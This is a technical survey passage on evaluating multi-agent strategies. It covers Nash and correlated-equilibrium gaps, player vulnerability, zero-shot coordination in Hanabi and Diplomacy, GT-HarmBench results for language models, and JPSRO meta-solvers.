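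Ties also occur in the Battle of the Sexes. Neither matching outcome pays both players more than the other does, and the product of the players' losses from deviating is 2 at each, so neither criterion selects between them.

With more than two players, selection theories can pick different equilibria. Suppose each hunter who chooses Stag gets 1 if everyone else does too and 0 otherwise, while a hunter who chooses Hare gets 0.4. A rule proposed by the economist Werner Güth extends the product of losses to any number of players, and it selects Stag however many hunters there are, because 0.6 is more than 0.4. Harsanyi and Selten's full definition of risk dominance starts from a guess about the other players, which here is that each independently chooses Stag with probability 0.6. With three hunters, the other two both choose Stag with probability 0.36, so the expected payoff from Stag is below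 the 0.4 from Hare, and (Hare, Hare, Hare) is risk-dominant.

People do not reliably follow either criterion. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium* reports an experiment with a two-player coordination game in which one equilibrium was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, yet only half the subjects chose the corresponding strategy. A selection theory is therefore of limited use to a player whose partner does not follow it.

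### Hanabi and partners who trained apart

In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see each other's cards but not their own. They use a limited supply of hints to help each other play the cards of each colour in order, for a maximum shared score of 25. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained twelve agents with the Simplified Action Decoder, then the leading reinforcement-learning method for the game. The agents differed in network design and random seed. They averaged 23.97 when each played with a copy of itself, but only 2.52 when they were paired with each other, a test called cross-play.

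The Nash gap barely reflects this weakness when an agent plays with its copy. The players share one score, so neither can gain more than 25 − 23.97 = 1.03 on average by deviating, and the gap is at most about 2. In a mismatched pair, either player could raise the score from 2.52 to about 24 by switching to a copy of its partner, so the gap is at least about 43. As in the Battle of the Sexes, combining strategies from two profiles with small gaps can produce a profile with a very large one.

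The agents failed when paired because they had learned different private codes. One used a hint about a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents that train with copies of themselves settle on one of the nine, so two separately trained agents match only a ninth of the time and average 0.11. They would do better to pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one a stranger can identify. Payoff dominance doesn't solve the problem, because it rules out the 0.9 lever and doesn't distinguish among the other nine.

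Their remedy, other-play, relabels the colours at random for each player during training, so that codes based on particular colours stop working. In Hanabi it raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Adding a training task in which the agent predicts whether its cards are playable raised it to 22.07. Self-play scores stayed between 23.93 and 24.09 across all versions, so the improvement did not show in the self-play score or in the bound it places on the gap. Twenty members of a board game club also scored higher with the improved agent, averaging 15.75 with it and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

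Six years later, the best methods produce agents that coordinate well with others trained the same way, but not with other players. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) treats coordination with strangers as a problem of equilibrium selection. It tests a learning method that strongly rewards random behaviour during training, which discourages arbitrary codes. The agents scored 24.48 with copies of themselves and 24.43 with agents from other runs of the method, so the separate runs had learned compatible ways to play. But other players played differently, and the agents scored only 11.64 with bots trained on human games and 4.41 with Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows conventions popular among human players.

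Sharing the conventions in advance helped. Chirra and colleagues gave language models a written description of the human conventions and had them write programs to play the game. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 20.25 with Will-Hanabi when it had the description and 14.87 when it didn't. The programs written with the description scored 21.81 in self-play, which was lower than the self-play score of the agents that scored 4.41 with Will-Hanabi. The researchers then trained neural networks in self-play while steering them towards the moves such a program would make. The networks guided by GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 24.28 in self-play and 21.97 with Will-Hanabi.

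### Equilibrium and welfare in GT-HarmBench

In Hanabi, everyone wants the same outcome and the difficulty is agreeing on how to reach it. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in games where an equilibrium may not maximise social welfare, the sum of the players' payoffs. The scenarios came from a public catalogue of AI risks. GPT-5.1 turned the risks that involved several parties into stories with the structure of a two-player game. After filtering, 1,535 scenarios remained, including 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas, 379 games of Chicken and 317 Stag Hunts. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, the defence ministers of two rival states each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment.

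In Chicken, each player can be cautious or aggressive. Suppose two cautious players get 3 each, two aggressive players get 0 each, and if only one player is aggressive, that player gets 4 and the other gets 1. The pure equilibria are the two outcomes in which exactly one player is aggressive, with a total payoff of 5 and a gap of zero. If both players are cautious, the total payoff is 6 but the gap is 2, because each player could gain 1 by switching to aggression.

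For each scenario, a model read the story from both sides and chose an action for each side separately. Cobben and colleagues then recorded whether the two choices together gave the highest possible welfare and whether they formed a pure Nash equilibrium. The table shows both rates as percentages of scenarios:

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma: best welfare | Prisoner's Dilemma: equilibrium | Chicken: best welfare | Chicken: equilibrium | Stag Hunt: best welfare | Stag Hunt: equilibrium |
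|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98 | 1 | 92 | 1 | 70 | 89 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75 | 9 | 90 | 4 | 72 | 80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59 | 21 | 91 | 3 | 31 | 73 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44 | 27 | 89 | 6 | 55 | 76 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66 | 14 | 89 | 3 | 39 | 72 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 49 | 20 | 66 | 25 | 64 | 70 |
| GPT-4o | 79 | 5 | 88 | 8 | 72 | 82 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 91 | 54 | 39 | 20 | 69 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9 | 76 | 79 | 17 | 31 | 67 |
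| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 53 | 91 | 2 | 85 | 88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 | 6 | 87 | 8 | 84 | 92 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77 | 4 | 71 | 17 | 79 | 88 |
| Qwen3 30B | 13 | 51 | 44 | 27 | 38 | 49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27 | 40 | 36 | 31 | 85 | 87 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 | 65 | 87 | 6 | 26 | 56 |
| **Average** | 47 | 32 | 77 | 13 | 57 | 76 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, ranking the models by how often they reach equilibrium puts Grok 4.1 Fast first and Claude 4.5 Opus last, while ranking them by welfare puts Claude 4.5 Opus first and Grok 4.1 Fast last. In Chicken, the same outcome can count toward both the equilibrium rate and the welfare rate, because in a third of the scenarios an outcome in which one side gives way has the same total payoff as mutual caution.

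In the Stag Hunt, the best outcome is also an equilibrium, so the rate of reaching any equilibrium minus the rate of reaching the best outcome gives the share of scenarios in which a model settled on the worse equilibrium. That share was 49% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 6% for GPT-5 Nano. Both models reached an equilibrium about 70% of the time, so a test that checks only for equilibrium would score them about the same.

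These results depend heavily on how Cobben and colleagues presented the games. When they removed the stories from the Prisoner's Dilemmas and showed only the payoffs, the average equilibrium rate rose to 91%. Claude 4.5 Opus went from cooperating in almost every scenario to almost always defecting. A story about weapons or patients may give a model reasons to cooperate that the payoffs leave out. If so, the calculated deviation gains do not reflect what the model is trying to achieve. The models were also advising someone on a single decision, and all of them are older than those Chirra and colleagues used.

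Cobben and colleagues also paired the choices of different models. They could reuse the original answers because the stories do not identify the other side's model. Average welfare accuracy over all the games fell from 63% for a model paired with itself to 57% for mixed pairs. Models that did well with their own copies lost the most, and Claude 4.5 Opus dropped by 44 percentage points in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Mixed pairs did better only in the Battle of the Sexes, by 6 points, because two copies of the same model often both chose their own preferred option.

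## What protects a player when there are more than two

The Nash gap measures how much players could gain by deviating. A player about to face unfamiliar opponents may care more about how much it could lose if those opponents deviate. In two-player constant-sum games, one number measures both. With three players, the two amounts can differ completely, even if the payoffs always add up to zero.

### Incentive to deviate and harm from deviation

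MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, call the possible loss a player's vulnerability. At a profile π, it is

Vulᵢ(π) = uᵢ(π) − [ min over π₋ᵢ′ of uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ′) ]

Player i's vulnerability is the drop in its payoff when it keeps its strategy and everyone else switches to whatever hurts it most. The others may all switch at once, but they randomise independently.

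In a two-player constant-sum game, player 2 can lower player 1's payoff only by raising its own by the same amount. Player 1's vulnerability therefore equals player 2's deviation gain, and both are zero at an equilibrium.

A third player breaks this link. Suppose player 3 decides whether player 2 pays player 1 one unit or the reverse, and the other two have no choices:

| Player 3's decision | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
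|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2 pays player 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Player 1 pays player 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Players 1 and 2 have no choices to make, and player 3 gets 0 whatever it does. Every profile therefore has a Nash gap of 0, including those in which player 3 randomises, yet player 1's payoff can be anything from −1 to 1. If player 3's current choice gives player 1 a payoff of 1, player 1's vulnerability is 2, because player 3 could switch and reduce that payoff to −1.

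This can happen even when player 3 is not exactly indifferent. Suppose player 3 also collects a fee of 0.01 from player 2 whenever player 2 pays. The only equilibrium is now the one in which player 2 pays, and player 1's vulnerability there is still 2. Player 3's stability margin is 0.01, so if player 3 makes a mistake, player 1 loses 200 times as much as player 3 does.

The gap does reflect this kind of harm if the victim can avoid it. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) gives a three-player zero-sum example in which one player's switch leaves its own payoff unchanged but moves one unit from another player to the third. The player who loses the unit could get it back by changing its own action, so the gap rises from 0 to 1. In the payment game, player 1 cannot recover its loss this way, and the gap stays at 0.

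### Adding a dummy player

A constant total is a weak condition with three players, because a simple construction turns any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game. Add a dummy player who has no choices and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two:

u₃ = −(u₁ + u₂)

MacQueen (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play via Polymatrix Decomposability*, uses the construction to show that equilibrium strategies lose their guarantee in zero-sum games with more than two players. Here it is applied to the Battle of the Sexes, with the dummy's payoff last:

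| | Opera | Football |
|---|---|---|
| **Opera** | 2, 1, −3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| **Football** | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 2, −3 |

The dummy cannot deviate and the other players' payoffs are unchanged, so the deviation gains and equilibria are also unchanged. A zero-sum game with more than two players can therefore have equilibria with different payoffs, and combining strategies from different equilibria may not produce an equilibrium. Social welfare doesn't help rank the outcomes, because it is zero in every cell.

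### When no fixed strategy is safe

Dummies are artificial, but the same problem arises when all three players have real choices. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a majority vote in which each player picks 0 or 1. If all three agree, everyone's payoff is 0. Otherwise, the two players in the majority get 1/2 each and the third gets −1.

Everyone picking 0 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone picking 1. A player who follows one equilibrium loses 1 if both opponents follow the other. The safest strategy is to toss a coin, but even that loses 1/2 on average if the opponents pick the same number. The game is symmetric and zero-sum, so an equal share is 0, and no fixed strategy can guarantee it.

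Ge and colleagues show that a player can secure approximately an equal share if all opponents use the same strategy and change it slowly enough for the player to learn it. Copying that strategy would earn the equal share, 0, by symmetry, so a best response earns at least 0.

These conditions are less restrictive than they sound, because in an n-player game on a platform with N users, facing n − 1 randomly chosen users is almost the same as facing n − 1 copies of the average user. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the expected payoffs in the two cases differ by at most 2(n − 2)²/N, which is 0.0032 for a six-player game with 10,000 users.

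Learning about the opponents protects a player, while self-play may not. In one experiment, the opponents in the majority vote picked 1 in 51% of rounds. In roughly half of their runs, several versions of self-play settled on always picking 0, which loses about 0.01 per round. A learning rule trained against the actual opponents always settled on 1 and won about 0.01 per round. In a 30-player game designed to mislead self-play, self-play had an average payoff of −12.67, compared with 1 for the rule trained against the actual opponents. Opponents who adapted could still easily exploit all the learned strategies, including the successful ones.

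### Games that split into two-player contests

MacQueen and Wright restrict the game instead of the opponents. In a polymatrix game, each pair of players plays a separate two-player game. A player uses the same strategy in all its games and adds up the payoffs. If all the players' payoffs always sum to the same constant, one can rewrite them so that every pairwise game is constant-sum too.

The payment game has this structure. Player 3 plays one zero-sum game against player 1 and another against player 2, and whatever it wins in one it loses in the other. Switching would gain it 2 against player 1 but lose it 2 against player 2, so it is indifferent overall.

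So a constant-sum polymatrix game can still leave a player exposed. MacQueen and Wright call the missing condition subgame stability. A profile is γ-subgame stable if no player could gain more than γ by deviating in any one pairwise game, considered alone. Each pairwise game is constant-sum, so an opponent who can gain at most γ in it can take at most γ from the other player. With n − 1 opponents, a player can lose at most (n − 1)γ in total. In the payment game, player 1 has a real contest with only one opponent, where γ is 2, so it can lose at most 2, which equals its vulnerability.

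Their own example, Offense-Defense, gives all three players a choice. Player 0 can relax or defend, and players 1 and 2 can each attack player 0 or attack each other. Each attack on player 0 takes one unit from it if it is relaxing. If players 1 and 2 attack each other, the attacks cancel out, but if only one of them attacks player 0, it loses a unit to the other. In one equilibrium, player 0 relaxes while the other two attack each other, because either of them would win one unit and lose another if it alone attacked player 0. If both attack player 0, each wins a unit and player 0 loses two. Here γ is 1 and player 0 has two opponents, so the limit is two units, which again matches the loss exactly.

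Few real games split up this neatly. MacQueen and Wright therefore measure a game's distance δ from the class, which is the most that any player's payoff differs, at any profile, from its payoff in the closest constant-sum polymatrix game. Their main result is

Vulᵢ ≤ (n − 1)γ + 2δ

The first term is what the opponents can take in the pairwise games. The second allows for approximation error, because vulnerability is the difference between the current payoff and the worst one, and each can be off by δ. The bound requires every approximate equilibrium of the nearby polymatrix game, up to a tolerance of 2nδ, to be γ-subgame stable.

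The result applies to self-play with no-regret algorithms, which ensure that no fixed strategy would have done noticeably better on average over training. The players' choices may become correlated during training because they share a history. Against new opponents, a player keeps only its own strategy and loses that coordination. The bound covers this loss as well as deliberate attempts to harm the player.

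### Testing the bound

A second version of the theorem requires the game to be close to polymatrix only on the strategies that learning algorithms produce, and it guarantees protection only against opponents who use those strategies. For example, MacQueen and Wright describe a betting game that splits exactly into pairwise games once players stop folding good cards, a mistake that learning soon removes.

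They tested this version on three-player Leduc poker, which uses eight cards instead of six. They ran CFR+ 900 times from different random starting points, divided the results into 30 groups, and fitted a polymatrix game to each group. On average, δ was 0.009 and γ was 0.004, which gives a bound of 0.026. The bounds were on average 2.5 times the largest loss they measured when strategies from the same group met, so that loss was about 0.01. MacQueen found smaller averages for three-player Kuhn poker, with δ at 0.0037 and γ at 0.00015.

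A miniature version of Hanabi gave the opposite result. One player sees which of two hands has been dealt and sends one of two signals, and the other two must both choose the matching action. All three get 1 if they succeed and 0 otherwise. Separate training runs learned opposite codes, so the vulnerability was about 1, the highest possible. The fitted values were 0.5 for δ and almost 0 for γ, which gave a bound of 1.

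The poker results are good evidence about opponents trained in the same way, but they provide little evidence about people or about programs designed to harm the player. The CFR+ strategies in each Leduc group also played fairly alike. The distributions of outcomes they produced never differed by more than 0.26 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

The bound is also more useful as an explanation than as a test. Computing it this way requires a set of learned strategies, and anyone who has those can measure the vulnerability directly by playing them against each other. The bound does offer a reason why self-play transfers well in small poker games and badly in Hanabi. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that the same reason explains self-play's success in multiplayer Texas hold'em, which is too large to check.

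### Three-player poker

Ganzfried and colleagues had no such theory in 2018, when their equilibrium agent for three-player Kuhn poker won more chips than any of its ten opponents from a class project. They used the four-card version and repeated each match with the same cards in all six seating orders, so luck probably doesn't explain the result.

The result is weaker evidence for equilibrium play in general. They chose an equilibrium that earlier work had singled out for its worst-case payoff against opponents who also play equilibria from the known family, rather than an arbitrary one. One agent lost about 956,000 chips, roughly 60% of all the losses, so success also depended partly on how much each agent won from very weak players. MacQueen's later measurements suggest that three-player Kuhn poker is also unusually forgiving, at least among strategies learned by self-play.

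Exact methods still fail on even slightly larger versions. Ganzfried reports that an improved exact method solved the four-card game in 1.1 seconds but could not solve the five-card game in eight hours, and knows of no exact algorithm that can. Researchers still use self-play without a guarantee. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trains agents for three-player Liar's Poker with R-NaD. It acknowledges that the method may not converge with more than two players and that even an equilibrium would not protect a player against the worst case.

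Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, starts from a complete strategy and recalculates parts of it during play. In two-player zero-sum games, some ways of doing this never increase exploitability. When Li and Huang applied the standard two-player method to three-player games, it raised the largest deviation gain by more than 0.02 antes in 29% of updates in Kuhn poker and 2% in Leduc poker.

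They also proved a limit on the increase. The limit depends on what the updating player could already have gained in that part of the game, what its opponents could gain there after the update, the error in the new solution, and any change in the players' total payoff, which is zero in constant-sum games. A program can calculate the limit after each update and keep its old strategy if the limit is too high. In the tests, this check rejected every harmful update while accepting 41% of all updates in Kuhn poker and 86% in Leduc poker. But the check controls only the incentive to deviate. Li and Huang note that their measure differs from vulnerability, so an update can pass the check and still leave the player open to harm.

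### Seven-player Diplomacy

The clearest failure of self-play in a large constant-sum game came in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Players need to cooperate even in the version without negotiation. For example, a unit can support another player's attack only if the two orders match. The players' scores add to 100%, so an equal share is 14.3%.

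Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of the game it beat top human players, with an average score of 87% over 26 games. In the full game, its results depended on who else was playing. The researchers put one agent among six copies of another, including SearchBot, which had learned from human games, and an agent trained by a similar method to DORA's but starting from human data:

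| Single agent | Six copies of | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Agent started from human data | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent started from human data | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Agent started from human data | 2.2% |

Every outsider did very badly among six copies of DORA, so DORA was not simply a weak player. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that separate training runs reached incompatible equilibria, as in the Battle of the Sexes. The two runs of DORA support this, because they differed only in their random seed but scored well below an equal share against each other. However, the scores alone don't establish that any of these groups was close to an equilibrium. A program trained specifically to beat the two-player version of DORA won over 85% of its games against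 it, so that version's success was not due to low exploitability.

The next agent, Diplodocus, also learned through self-play but was penalized for straying from a policy that imitated human players. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, entered two versions of it in a 200-game tournament, with one agent and six people in each game. The better version averaged a score of 27% and ranked first of the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. Each agent played only 50 games, and with a standard error of 3 points, DORA's score is consistent with an equal share of one seventh. Diplodocus scored clearly above that share, but its margin over the best human players is too small to be conclusive. A simpler agent, trained only to do well against the imitation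 policy, averaged 23%, so much of the improvement over DORA may have come from modeling how people play.

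## Reporting payoff beside the gap: Nash, correlated and coarse correlated gaps

One response to the failures of the Nash gap is to report the players' payoffs next to it. In *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers*, Marris, Muller and colleagues (2021) proposed this for games that are not two-player constant-sum, taking high payoff and stability together as the sign of a strong set of policies. They also measured stability against two broader kinds of equilibrium, in which players coordinate their choices through a shared signal.

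### Why one number is not enough

Judging outcomes by payoff alone can favour ones that may not last, such as (C, C) in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while judging them by the gap alone can lead us to accept poor equilibria, such as (Hare, Hare) in the Stag Hunt. Reporting both numbers lets us rank (Stag, Stag) above (Hare, Hare), because it has a higher payoff and the same gap. The two numbers don't rank (C, C) against (D, D), because (C, C) has the higher payoff but (D, D) has the smaller gap. They do show how much payoff players give up in the stable outcome.

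### Correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

In the Battle of the Sexes, the two people could toss a coin that both can see, then go to the opera on heads and to the football on tails. Each has an expected payoff of 1.5, compared with 2/3 in the mixed equilibrium. Neither has a reason to go against the coin, since whoever does so spends the evening alone and gets 0. The coin produces a joint distribution, with probability 1/2 on (Opera, Opera) and 1/2 on (Football, Football), that no pair of independent strategies can produce.

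More generally, a mediator (or correlation device) draws a profile from a joint distribution that everyone knows and privately tells each player its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from a recommendation after hearing it, even by using it to infer what the others will probably do. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by opting out before hearing a recommendation and committing to one fixed strategy.

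The second condition is weaker, because a player who gains by committing to a fixed strategy in advance must also gain by switching to it after at least one recommendation. Every correlated equilibrium is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium is both.

A shared signal can raise the total payoff above that of any Nash equilibrium. In the earlier example of Chicken, the best Nash equilibria have a total payoff of 5. Suppose a device picks each outcome except mutual aggression with probability 1/3 and tells each player only their own action. A player told "aggressive" knows the other is cautious, so obeying earns 4 and switching earns 3. A player told "cautious" knows the other is equally likely to be cautious or aggressive, so caution earns (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and aggression earns (4 + 0)/2 = 2. Neither player can gain by disobeying, and the expected total is (6 +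 5 + 5)/3 = 5.33, the highest of any correlated equilibrium in this game.

These equilibria are also generally much easier to compute than Nash equilibria. Their conditions are linear inequalities in the probabilities, so a linear program can find one, or even the one with the highest total payoff. As Marris and colleagues note, any weighted average of correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, which is why the coin toss between the opera and the football works.

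### The value and the three gaps

Let σ(π) be the probability that a joint distribution gives to the profile π. Player i's value is its expected payoff:

Vᵢ(σ) = Σ over π of σ(π) uᵢ(π)

Adding up the values gives social welfare. Now suppose player i ignores its recommendations and always uses πᵢ′, while the others follow theirs. The most it can earn this way is

Bᵢ(σ) = max over πᵢ′ of [ Σ over π of σ(π) uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ]

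If the players randomise independently, the Nash gap is the sum of the differences:

Nash gap(σ) = Σ over i of [ Bᵢ(σ) − Vᵢ(σ) ]

The CCE gap applies the same comparison to any joint distribution, but counts negative differences as zero:

CCE gap(σ) = Σ over i of max{ 0, Bᵢ(σ) − Vᵢ(σ) }

For the CE gap, the player chooses a separate best response to each recommendation. Let σ(πᵢ) be the probability that player i hears πᵢ, and let σ(π₋ᵢ | πᵢ) be the probability of the others' strategies when it does. Its gain from the best switch after hearing πᵢ is

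gᵢ(πᵢ) = max over πᵢ′ of [ Σ over π₋ᵢ of σ(π₋ᵢ | πᵢ) ( uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ) ]

and the gap averages these gains over the recommendations and adds up the players:

CE gap(σ) = Σ over i of Σ over πᵢ of σ(πᵢ) max{ 0, gᵢ(πᵢ) }

When players randomise independently, a recommendation gives a player no information about the others' actions, so all three gaps are equal. When their choices are correlated, the CE gap is at least as large as the CCE gap.

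The CCE and CE gaps can be far apart, as in Rock, Paper, Scissors. If a joint strategy puts probability 1/3 on each of the three ties, both players always make the same choice and earn 0. A player who instead commits to any one move in advance meets Rock, Paper and Scissors equally often and still earns 0, so the CCE gap is 0. But a player who is told to play Rock knows that the opponent will also play Rock, and can win 1 by playing Paper. A winning switch also exists for the other two recommendations, so each player can gain 1 and the CE gap is 2. Garrido-Merchán uses this example and gives the gain as 1/3 per round, which counts only the switch after one of the three recommendations.

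In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a device could pick one player at random to cooperate while the other defects. This puts probability 1/2 on each of (C, D) and (D, C), and each player's expected payoff is 0.5. A player who switches to always defecting would still face a cooperator half the time and earn (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6, a gain of 0.1. If the players toss separate coins instead, always defecting still earns 0.6, but each player's expected payoff from the coin tosses is only 0.45, so the gain is 0.15. Correlation therefore raises the payoff here and reduces the gain from deviating, even though each player cooperates half the time in both cases.

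| Game and joint distribution | Value to each player | CCE gap | CE gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma: (C, C) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: half (C, D), half (D, C) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: separate coin tosses | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: (D, D) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Chicken: a third on each outcome except mutual aggression | 2.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Rock, Paper, Scissors: a third on each tie | 0 | 0 | 2 |

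Garrido-Merchán shows that in games with two players and two actions each, a distribution is a correlated equilibrium exactly when it is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The correlated and coarse correlated gaps can still differ in size away from equilibrium.

If σ is the record of play over a training run, then Bᵢ(σ) − Vᵢ(σ) is player i's average regret, which is how much more it would have earned per round by playing one fixed strategy throughout. No-regret algorithms push this regret towards zero or below, so the CCE gap of the record also shrinks, but the CE gap may not. For example, two no-regret learners could settle into permanent ties in Rock, Paper, Scissors, and a researcher who monitored only their regret would not notice a problem.

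### Why negative gains count as zero

In the Battle of the Sexes, following the coin toss gives player 1 an expected payoff of 1.5. If they commit to the opera instead, they meet player 2 half the time and expect 1. If they commit to the football, they expect 0.5. The best commitment therefore pays 0.5 less than following the coin, so Bᵢ(σ) − Vᵢ(σ) is −0.5. Marris and colleagues explain that a best response of this kind gives up the player's correlation with the others, which can lose more than the response gains. The Nash gap is never negative, because players who randomise independently have no correlation to give up.

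If the sum included negative gains, one player's loss from deviating could cancel another's gain. Suppose player 2 no longer cares about company and gets 2 from the football and 1 from the opera, wherever player 1 goes. Following the coin gives player 2 an average of 1.5, and always going to the football gives 2, a gain of 0.5. Adding player 1's −0.5 would bring the total to 0, even though player 2 would gain by ignoring the coin. Counting the negative gain as zero gives the correct gap of 0.5.

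The same precaution does not change the CE gap if the best responses are exact, because a player can always obey the recommendation. It matters only if a learning algorithm supplies the responses and finds one that does worse than obeying.

### The stability margin

Like the Nash gap, the correlated gaps leave out the stability margin. An equilibrium is strict if every player would lose by switching, and weak if some player has an equally good alternative. For a pure strict equilibrium π, player i's margin is

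mᵢ(π) = uᵢ(π) − max over pure πᵢ′ other than πᵢ of uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ)

The definition leaves out mixed alternatives because a hunter who switches to Hare only once in a thousand rounds loses almost nothing. In the Stag Hunt, the equilibrium with the higher payoff is less firm, with a margin of 1 compared with 3 for the other equilibrium.

The margin can affect which equilibrium agents play. Garrido-Merchán calculated the long-run behaviour of log-linear learning, in which agents usually choose their best response but sometimes make mistakes, and mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer. In a Stag Hunt with equilibria worth 4 and 3, agents who made very few mistakes spent 99.995% of their time at the equilibrium worth 3. An evaluation that reported only value and gap would favour the equilibrium worth 4.

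Marris and colleagues associate stricter equilibria with higher payoffs, and *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) says that strict equilibria tend to have higher payoffs. This is because, if the other players' behaviour stays the same, any increase in a player's equilibrium payoff adds the same amount to its loss from deviating. But equilibria can also differ in what a deviator earns. A player who deviates from (Stag, Stag) still catches a hare worth 3, while one who deviates from (Hare, Hare) gets nothing.

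The definition of strictness also affects the answer. *Deviation Ratings* looks for the coarse correlated equilibrium from which players would lose the most by committing to a fixed strategy in advance. Neither pure equilibrium of the Stag Hunt is strict in this sense, because a hunter loses nothing by committing to the action the equilibrium already prescribes. The strictest distribution puts probability 3/4 on (Stag, Stag) and 1/4 on (Hare, Hare). Each hunter's expected payoff is 3.75, and committing to either animal would pay 3, a loss of 0.75. The strictest equilibrium therefore pays 3 by the first definition and 3.75 by the second, and (Stag, Stag) pays more than both.

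In games with many moves, the margin is often zero because two policies that differ only in situations that never arise earn the same payoff. Almost any equilibrium in these games is therefore weak. The margin is more informative when the players have a short list of clearly different strategies.

### How JPSRO works

Marris and colleagues used value and gap to test a training algorithm, Joint Policy-Space Response Oracles (JPSRO). Like the double oracle method, it builds up a list of policies by adding best responses. The difference is that it responds to a joint distribution, so the policies on the list can work together. It operates on a meta-game, in which choosing a strategy means choosing a whole policy from the list:

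1. Start with one policy for each player.
2. Calculate every player's payoff for every combination of the policies found so far.
3. Use a rule, the meta-solver, to choose a joint distribution over these combinations.
4. Find each player's best response to that distribution and add it to the player's list.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no best response brings any gain.

The CCE version of the algorithm finds one best response for each player against the other players' overall mixture. The CE version finds one for each recommendation the player might receive, but in the experiments it added only the response with the largest gain.

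If the meta-solver always chooses a coarse correlated equilibrium of the meta-game, the CCE version must end at a coarse correlated equilibrium of the full game, because a game has only finitely many deterministic policies and the algorithm cannot stop while a new one would bring a gain. The CE version has the matching guarantee for correlated equilibria. Both guarantees apply only to the gap, not to the value.

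The researchers also had to decide which joint distribution to evaluate, because a meta-solver may choose a distribution to encourage exploration, not for anyone to play. They therefore measured value and gap under both the meta-solver's own distribution and the meta-game equilibrium with the highest welfare. The second measurement treats all meta-solvers alike, but it shows only what the policies could achieve if someone then picked the best equilibrium for the players.

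### Which meta-solvers reached a low gap and a high value

The experiments used three games small enough to compute best responses and payoffs exactly, so differences in the results came from the meta-solvers. Each run could take up to six hours. Some meta-solvers always chose an equilibrium of the meta-game: the one with the highest welfare, the strictest, a random one, or the one that spreads probability most evenly over the profiles (the maximum Gini equilibrium). Older meta-solvers included a uniform mixture, projected replicator dynamics (which approximates a Nash equilibrium by imitating evolution), and α-Rank (which models how a population would drift between profiles).

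In three-player Kuhn poker, every equilibrium meta-solver found policies that could support an equilibrium. So did projected replicator dynamics and α-Rank, although α-Rank was slow and ran out of time. Payoffs in this game always sum to zero, so total value could not distinguish the results.

In Trade Comm, a fully cooperative game, each player privately receives one of three items, sends the other a single message, and proposes a trade. Both get 1 if the proposals are compatible and 0 otherwise. The game has many poor equilibria, because a player whose partner ignores messages has no reason to send useful ones. All the exact CCE meta-solvers reached the highest possible value, and α-Rank performed unexpectedly well. Projected replicator dynamics and the uniform mixture made no progress. A version of the maximum Gini meta-solver that allowed a small deviation gain failed to reach the highest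 value under the CCE version of JPSRO.

Sheriff is a bargaining game with mixed motives. A smuggler decides whether to carry contraband and offers bribes, and a sheriff decides whether to accept a bribe or inspect the goods. JPSRO found the equilibria with the highest welfare, which depend heavily on the kind of equilibrium:

| Highest-welfare equilibrium in Sheriff | Smuggler | Sheriff | Total |
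|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse correlated | 13.64 | 2.0 | 15.64 |
| Correlated | 0.82 | 0.0 | 0.82 |

Marris and colleagues cite this difference as a reason to aim for coarse correlated equilibria. But nearly all the extra payoff depends on the players committing to follow their recommendations before they hear them. Since no correlated equilibrium has a total payoff above 0.82, the coarse correlated equilibrium with a total of 15.64 must have a positive CE gap, which means at least one player would want to back out after hearing some recommendation.

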